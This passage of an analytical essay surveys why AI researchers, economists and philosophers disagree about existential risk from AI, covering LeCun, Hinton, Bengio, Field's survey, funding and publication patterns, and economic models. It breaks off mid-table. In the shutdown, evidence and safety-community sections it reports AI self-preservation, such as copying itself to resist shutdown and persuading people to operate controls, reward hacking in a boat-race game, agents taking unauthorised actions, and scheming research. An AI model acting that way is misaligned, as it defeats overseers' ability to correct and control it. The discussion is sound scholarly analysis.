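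So LeCun's orangutan example rebuts a claim that Hinton does not need to make. But Hinton's argument applies only to a system that pursues a goal and plans ahead, and in 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that a chatbot did either. That same year, Bengio pointed out in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how easily somebody could turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet, as the program AutoGPT had shown. By April 2026, LeCun was telling an audience at Brown University that everybody in AI was talking about systems that act in the world. He thought almost none of these systems could predict the results of their actions, which "might be dangerous". He was worried that they would be incompetent, not that they would seek power. Still, it is difficult to call AI a mere tool once companies are building it to act on its own.

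LeCun told TIME that making superintelligent systems safe was "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet had a good design for such a system. He proposes building objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He said that choosing those objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others claim.

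Bengio's argument about loopholes also bears on this proposal, although he aimed it at people who trust companies and existing laws to keep AI safe. Suppose a company gives an AI a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. Unless it can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rules, an AI that is good at searching for solutions will tend to find a reading that fits the words but defeats their purpose, as corporate lawyers do with laws. Lawmakers can then amend the law, but they may not get many chances to do so with an AI cleverer than the best legal team. Gates described a simple case in which designers wanted an AI to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points, so it circled in a corner collecting points and never finished the race.

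LeCun also compares AI with jet aircraft. He argues that nobody would put a thousand people on an untested jet, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers can study a crash and improve the next aeroplane, but Gates argued that people might get only one attempt with a very capable AI, because a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent a second. In Seoul, LeCun answered this worry by saying that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear. If he is right, there will be many small failures to learn from first. Much of the disagreement is about whether those failures would come early enough, and whether companies would slow down to learn from them.

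### People can always switch it off

Several of Gates's interviewees said that people would be able to stop a dangerous AI physically. Gates answered that a system able to reason as well as a person might expect this and prepare for it, for instance by copying itself to other computers. Other interviewees suggested not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down. But a machine that understands the world well enough to be useful would probably work out that machines have off switches. Hinton thought that keeping an AI away from levers and buttons would not help, since a machine more intelligent than people could persuade them to operate the controls for it.

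All these replies assume a system at least as capable as people. The objection was correct for the AI of 2022, as Gates acknowledged. He said that nothing of the kind happened in current systems, which were not good enough at reasoning. Two years later, Bengio wrote that researchers had already found evidence of AI systems tending towards self-preservation and towards more control over their surroundings. A system that tries to avoid shutdown may still be far from able to do so, so his evidence weakens the belief that AI would never resist more than it weakens confidence that people could switch it off.

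An off switch also works only if someone is willing to use it. Some interviewees expected that people would notice and stop if AGI began to look dangerous. Gates doubted that people are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. Hinton agreed that it was "not unreasonable" to think the world would be better off without the technology, but he thought stopping it was unrealistic because of rivalry between nations and AI's usefulness in medicine.

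### The danger is speculation without evidence

Some of the researchers Gates spoke to said they would need to see examples in existing systems before they took an interest in alignment. Empirical scientists normally choose problems this way, but for most of the period there were few examples to show them. Wiener, for instance, could point only to a checkers program and a hypothetical bottle factory.

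Bengio concedes that nobody can model the future of AI as climate scientists model the climate. But he denies that this makes concern about AI a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should govern what people do. He notes that the median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5%, which is not tiny. This is a weak reply to another AI researcher, who would learn from it only that colleagues disagree. Those colleagues were also mostly giving rough guesses.

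He has a better argument about the burden of proof. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. A researcher can share Fermi's caution about what to assert and Szilard's about what to prepare for, refusing to predict a catastrophe while still wanting people to work on preventing one.

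There is now more evidence, but the two sides interpret it differently. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI took unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun blamed the people who had run the agents in a badly isolated environment, and said the agents had done what they were designed to do. Arthur Samuel gave Wiener much the same answer in 1960, but blaming the designers does not reduce the danger in either case. However, one containment failure is not evidence that AI systems seek power.

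LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he has not softened his position. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded". LeCun also told Axios to ignore the chief executives of AI companies because they gain from exaggerating how powerful their products are. That is a fair warning about executives, but it does not apply to Bengio, or to Hinton after he left Google. LeCun has interests too. AMI Labs is betting against language models, and in 2023 he told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

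### Field's survey

Severin Field turned these objections into a questionnaire. Field used a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, then reworded the nine most prominent as statements that people could agree or disagree with. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the answers of 111 of the 1,090 people invited, a 10% response rate. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

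The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each of seven statements, and the average answer in each of three groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
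| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

None of the objections had majority support, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42% said that AGI was too far away to worry about, at least 19% must have agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, because a catastrophe could come from misuse of AI well short of AGI. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

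Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that they could turn it off, and that others overstated the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and gave safety research a higher priority. Field calls these two distinct worldviews, which may be too strong. The opinions in each cluster are correlated, some only weakly, and Field does not count how many people belonged to either cluster. Many could have held a mixture.

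The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated Russell's text most favourably. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no significant difference between the texts.

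Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups that small could reveal only a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test. Of the people Gates's team contacted again five or six months after their interviews, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This doesn't prove persuasion, since the figure comes from friendly volunteers' self-reports and there was no comparison group, but it does suggest that an hour of discussion with somebody who answers objections may do more than an excerpt.

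### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Many respondents to Field's survey did not know the main ideas of AI safety. For instrumental convergence, 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Because some of that 63% had heard the name, more than 37% of respondents had heard of the idea. The paper's abstract is wrong to say that only 21% had.

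Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought they could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

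The cause could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A very small group may explain much of that correlation. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven rated the statements. They presumably all knew the term, which only about 23 people in the whole survey knew well or fairly well. Field does not report the correlation without them.

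Gates's interviews are a partial test of whether unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern, because very few of the interviewees worked on long-term safety. Those who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument about it, and 30 people who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument when Gates explained it. Half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though most did not know the technical name for the idea. Unfamiliarity probably explains why many researchers had no opinion. It is a weaker explanation for why people who knew the arguments, such as Etzioni and LeCun, rejected them, or why Bengio knew them for years without being alarmed.

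### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Bengio read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument about misaligned goals and thought it deserved attention, but as a problem for the distant future. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away" to him, and he expected great benefits long before any danger. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from current methods, so he saw little point in designing safeguards yet. He kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

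When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language than by its failures. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its makers had probably changed little besides using more computing power and data. Bengio had also spent two years on a method that might supply what these systems still lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and in spring 2023 he signed an open letter asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

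Hinton changed his mind at about the same time, and announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned to speak about the danger, and quoted him as saying, "I have suddenly switched my views". Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, adds that his age, 75, was also a reason for leaving. Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him for The New Yorker, said that Hinton had once expected AI to take perhaps a hundred years to reach its 2023 level, and so had seen no need to worry.

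Hinton changed his view partly because of a comparison between digital and biological learning. A company can run 10,000 copies of the same neural network, each studying different data. When one copy learns something, the company can transfer it to all the others by adjusting the strengths of their connections. People cannot do this because each brain is wired differently, so they have to explain things to one another slowly in words. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might already be as good as human intelligence and would become much better. At a later event at the University of Toronto, he again gave the rapid progress of language models and this advantage in sharing knowledge as his reasons.

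Hinton and Bengio came to expect machines to match people sooner than they had thought, so the first objection no longer persuaded them. Neither described being won over by a new argument about goals or control. Hinton called himself a "latecomer" to risks that others had discussed at length, and Bengio had known the arguments since at least 2019. Similarly, LeCun says he disagrees with Hinton because Hinton thinks language models are smarter than LeCun does.

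Bengio's second reason is emotional. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he did not take the safety arguments seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. In 2023 he wrote that researchers find it painful to consider that their life's work may be destructive, and that people in this position tend to look for reassuring arguments. This may well be true of some of his colleagues, but it wouldn't show that their arguments are wrong, and Bengio said his own thinking was probably biased too.

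## How careers, publishing and funding kept the subject small in universities

Before 2023, a young academic who accepted the arguments about AI risk had practical reasons to study something else. There were few established places to publish, many colleagues found the topic odd, and much of the funding came from a small circle of donors. In 2019, the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,701 papers, of which 9, or 0.3%, were about AI safety. These figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, and are based on a language model's classification of every accepted paper by its title and abstract.

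Publications and grants leave records that people can count. The claims about stigma and careers are less certain because they rest mostly on what a few researchers remember and are willing to say.

### Forums instead of journals

Universities hire and promote academics largely on their peer-reviewed publications. Early work on AI safety mostly appeared on LessWrong and in the reports of small institutes, which did little to help anyone get a university post. Some safety researchers chose not to publish in academic venues. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know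 how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

Many also thought peer review was too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. People who expected AGI within two years had little reason to wait for review, so they ended up publishing in different places from those who had to wait for it because they wanted a permanent academic post.

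As a result, nobody can simply look up how much safety research exists. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University had to write its own definition before it could count anything, because the field had no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories (*How we define AI safety tools*). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) ran into the same problem when they compared safety with ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from two specialist conferences, AIES and FAccT. No peer-reviewed conference dealt only with safety, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and collected another 1,397 by hand, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary metadata, and so missed some of the safety community's work.

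### Nothing to test

AI conferences tend to reward measurable results, usually a higher average score on a shared benchmark. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that safety research has a different aim. Navaie points out that most AI researchers would consider a success rate of 99.9% excellent, while a safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%. Safety researchers have to show that something will not happen, including in situations nobody has tried.

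A more basic difficulty before large language models was that no existing system could deceive its makers or plan to avoid correction, so researchers could write about such systems but not experiment on them. The safety papers that conferences later accepted fit this explanation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 2,328 of them from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and 457 were about training models to behave as intended. Researchers can do both kinds of work on existing models. Only 27 papers dealt with agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, and 8 with strategy and forecasting. Because the count covers only accepted papers, it doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the theoretical work or theorists never submitted it.

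### Stigma

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel toward somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". The forum LessWrong may have made this worse, because it hosts posts on transhumanism alongside those on alignment and has promoted unsubstantiated claims about how future AIs would reason. Krueger wrote that such claims led some established researchers to think people on the forum were very confident and knew very little.

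Krueger and Saphra both know the field well, but their testimony does not show how many people avoided the subject because of its reputation. Some of the neglect must have been due to ignorance, since most of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had never heard of AI alignment.

Pressure to publish is a poor explanation on its own, because AI ethics researchers complain of it too. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, three graduate students who work on the social harms of AI, describe how heavy workloads and the demand for constant output left them little time to question what they were learning to do. Yet AI ethics had two peer-reviewed conferences, while AI safety had none. Ethics researchers could also measure harm from systems already in use.

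### Money from effective altruists

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. They look for large problems that extra effort could help solve. The movement first concentrated on causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and later made existential risk from AI one of its main concerns. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, Transformer reports, so most safety organisations have turned to private donors, many of whom have strong ties to the movement.

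The best-known of these donors is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article.

Acknowledgements in conference papers confirm that Open Philanthropy was far ahead of other donors. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found it credited in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. That is only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available. The search used a fixed list of safety organisations and funders and missed some credits, so the true share is probably a little higher. Effective altruists still seem to have paid for much of the work of dedicated safety organisations but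 only a small part of the safety research at the big conferences.

Depending on a few donors is risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, nevertheless believe that its grants helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream.

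Donors can also influence which questions researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". He attributes the enthusiasm for this work, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. This is one critic's view, but it would matter if he were right, because interpretability is the largest category of safety papers.

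### How the safety community checks its own work

Ahmed and colleagues describe the people who worry about existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares both values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that hold it together:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group and joins the forums. The student then takes a job building language models to reduce the risks, spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums, and eventually realises that this community is also influencing journalists and governments. Ahmed and colleagues argue that such a community has merged its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand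 this before they can evaluate the claims.

The description is convincing, but most specialist fields train their own students and review their own papers. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they cannot show that this one is unusually closed. The fact that an author's friends agree with a claim also doesn't make it false.

There is more specific evidence that outside criticism would help. Researchers in natural language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they ignore the established conferences. The article also quotes a paper that compares research into scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The paper warns that a small group of researchers who already expect rogue behaviour may read too much into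 what they see.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification, with a scoring scheme and rules about which dangerous details researchers may keep secret. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine openly discussed limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case results or deliberate attacks, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim.

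The pilot is weak evidence. One person classified the papers, and by Navaie's own calculation the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. The test was also very hard to pass, because other people can rarely replicate a result before it has been published. It would be more informative to check for replications a few years later and do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers. The code is reasonable, but it would slow down researchers who left peer review because it was slow. Navaie accepts that anyone who adopted it alone would fall behind competitors, and so wants conferences, funders and laboratories to apply it.

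### Safety and ethics researchers as two networks

People who study AI safety or ethics are a small minority at AI conferences, even when the two groups are counted together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were not about either subject.

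| Keywords in the paper | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Both | 609 | 0.6% |
| Total | 6,442 | 6.3% |

Keywords are a crude way to sort papers. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, they found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model corrected most of these errors and agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time, but the keywords still determined whether a paper was labelled safety or ethics. "Explainability" counted as safety and "transparency" as ethics, though the two words often describe the same work. The safety list also included terms such as "robustness" and "prompt injection", so the share of papers about losing control of AI is certainly well below 2.8%. However, Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts,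 where much of that work appears.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same group. They used this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. The two groups are similar in size, so the share would have been about 50% if people had chosen their co-authors at random.

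The method produces some of this gap. An author's label depends on their papers, and co-authors share at least one, which makes their labels more alike. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but the network must also include people who do both. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would give at least one of them a mixed record. The other 17% of links must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom the analysis apparently assigned to one side. Such people make up 51% of the authors with two or more papers.

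Another of their measurements shows a real but smaller separation. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethics researchers were less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

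Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two fields depends on a few bridging authors. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of this dependence would exist in any network where a few prolific people write with everyone else. The division between the fields adds only a little. Losing the best-connected authors would still matter, because homophily rose to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the top 400.

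### What researchers say keeps them apart

In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, mainly to learn why so few of them do research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Such research is more common among ethics researchers. Technical researchers worked across disciplines significantly less often than those who study society or governance.

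The biggest barriers to research with people were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3. One interviewee lost the grant for a planned experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Career damage had the lowest rating, at 0.93. This is some evidence against the idea that career worries keep the fields apart, although people whose careers suffered badly may have left before the survey. Career damage was still a serious problem for some who stayed. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and AGI planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered to the student and make the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

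Some interviewees thought that safety and ethics researchers had similar goals but different methods, and that the hard part was finding the right people to work with. The interviewees may be unusually conciliatory, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together. Researchers who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms are less likely to attend.

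Even there the mixing was limited. One interviewee said that the safety groups had "money and presence", and another said that attempts to bridge the two fields "didn't quite work this year". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a conference but talk past each other. They recommend starting with problems that both fields already study. Comparing 3,550 papers, they found several, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly.

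### Growth since 2023

Safety is no longer a tiny subject at the main machine-learning conferences. The table shows counts for selected years from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. The 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
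| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, when conferences published the first large batch of research written after ChatGPT appeared. By then researchers had capable systems to experiment on, and well-known scientists had made the subject more respectable. The two changes came within a few months of each other, so the figures can't show which mattered more.

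Most of the growth came from outside the old community. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list. In 2026, the share was about 16%, or 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked. Students have become interested too. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

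Universities neglected the narrow subject of losing control of very capable AI, but AI safety in a much broader sense was never absent from them. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, using a machine-learning model to find almost anything that people commonly link to AI safety or security. The annual number more than quadrupled over the period but was still only about 2% of AI research, because the whole field was growing. In ETO's *AI safety*, the six organisations with the most articles from 2019 to 2024 were all academic, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588.

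Some universities set up centres for the subject before it was fashionable. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, lists two from 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Governments have mostly built their own institutions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), government-backed institutes for AI safety or security have spread to more countries. Bo and colleagues interviewed a researcher who also reviews grant applications and who saw funders becoming more open to work on how AI affects society.

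### Research moves into companies

While universities were becoming more interested in AI safety, the most advanced AI research was moving to companies. Less than ten years ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. Training a leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars and used more than 100,000 processors, according to Transformer. Stanford HAI reports that companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models and increasingly withhold details such as training code and model size. Companies also pay far more than universities, with the average computer science doctoral student receiving about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

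Krueger says many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Researchers who join a company also give up some control over what they can publish.

Companies still contribute to only a small share of the safety papers at conferences. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the more than 2,300 safety papers counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, and its staff joined projects run by others for the rest. These numbers understate the companies' safety work because they leave out internal work and anything published only as a report or blog post.

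## Economists, philosophers, physicists, mathematicians and social scientists

Most scholars outside computer science wrote nothing about extinction from AI, largely for reasons that came from their own disciplines. Career pressure explains their silence much less than it explains the silence of young computer scientists, because a tenured economist or physicist could write about AI without pleasing machine-learning reviewers or AI safety donors.

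### Economists

Economists have studied machines that replace workers for two centuries, and most of them treated AI as another such machine. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, looked for signs of runaway growth in economic data and concluded in 2021 that it was not near. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined the share of tasks that AI was likely to affect with the cost savings seen in experiments, and concluded that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. An economist who expects so small a gain has little reason to ask whether AI could end humanity.

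Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low real interest rates suggested investors did not expect AI to make people either dead or very rich within thirty years. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, and when people save less, real interest rates rise. Low rates are good evidence about what investors believed, but investors may not have thought about the question, and traders who expect extinction have little incentive to bet on it because they would have little time to spend the profit.

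Charles I. Jones of Stanford University is the best-known exception. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) he asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, consumption grows by 10% for every year that people use AI, and each of those years carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. People can stop at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Using AI for another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption then matters less to them relative to staying alive.

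The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to become about 55 times richer if they survive. If the benefit of extra income falls off somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. But when Jones supposed that AI would also cure diseases and lengthen lives, even cautious people accepted a much larger gamble, because AI could now save lives as well as end them. Jones invented the 10% and the 1% for illustration, so the model can't show whether anyone should stop AI, but it does show that two people who agree on the danger could reasonably disagree about what to do.

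In a later paper, Jones compared AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He argued that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified even for people who cared nothing about future generations, though how much that spending would reduce the risk is largely a guess.

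### "We Must Act Now"

Many more economists spoke up in July 2026 about a different danger, AI's impact on the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed by 13 July. The organisers counted 16 Nobel laureates among them, while Reuters counted 15 in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). Two days later the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

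In the four-sentence statement, the signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention risks, "including large-scale job displacement", and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. They say economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

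None of this is about extinction or loss of control, and signing does not show what a person thinks about either. Yoshua Bengio, who fears extinction, signed, as the Daily Herald reported. Tyler Cowen, an economist who complained in 2023 that the people predicting doom had not produced a formal model of it, also signed. Jones, who had produced such a model, signed too, according to 凤凰网科技's *诺奖得主等200多位专家发声明* (2026).

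Axios attributed the statement's broad support to its short, vague text. Paul Krugman signed from the left and the historian Niall Ferguson from the right. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* also lists Ben Bernanke, Joseph Stiglitz and senior people from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories had different reasons. Korinek thought societies might have only a few years to adapt to AI, compared with the decades they had for steam and electricity. Acemoglu objected to the pursuit of AGI itself, which he called "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and wanted companies to build something else. He could sign despite his low estimate of 2024 because signatories had to agree only that AI *may* become much more powerful.

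John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought the statement absurd. Policymakers, he wrote, were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it. He has a point about the statement's fourth sentence, which contains no policy. The Decoder adds that studies had not yet found a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole. But the signatories were partly asking for research, which is sensible when nobody knows what is coming. A news release from Korinek's own university (UVA Darden, 2026) called the statement one contribution to an unsettled debate.

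### Philosophers

Philosophers, mainly Nick Bostrom, supplied much of the argument about existential risk, but the profession as a whole was slow to discuss it. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, noted this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off.

Chalmers turned I. J. Good's intelligence explosion into an argument with separate premises that others could dispute. He argued that people will build a machine as intelligent as themselves and, if they use a method they can keep improving, will soon build a more intelligent one. That machine could then design a better one, and so on, as Good had described. The process continues only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought something could still prevent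 this, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, disputes the proportional gains. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment, can also hold up everything else. These are strong reasons to doubt that self-improvement would speed up without limit. But chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers, and a company could add AI researchers far faster than people can train doctoral students.

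The case for existential risk can also do without an explosion. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke it into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), each with a probability that assumes the steps before it and covers the period up to 2070:

| Step | Probability |
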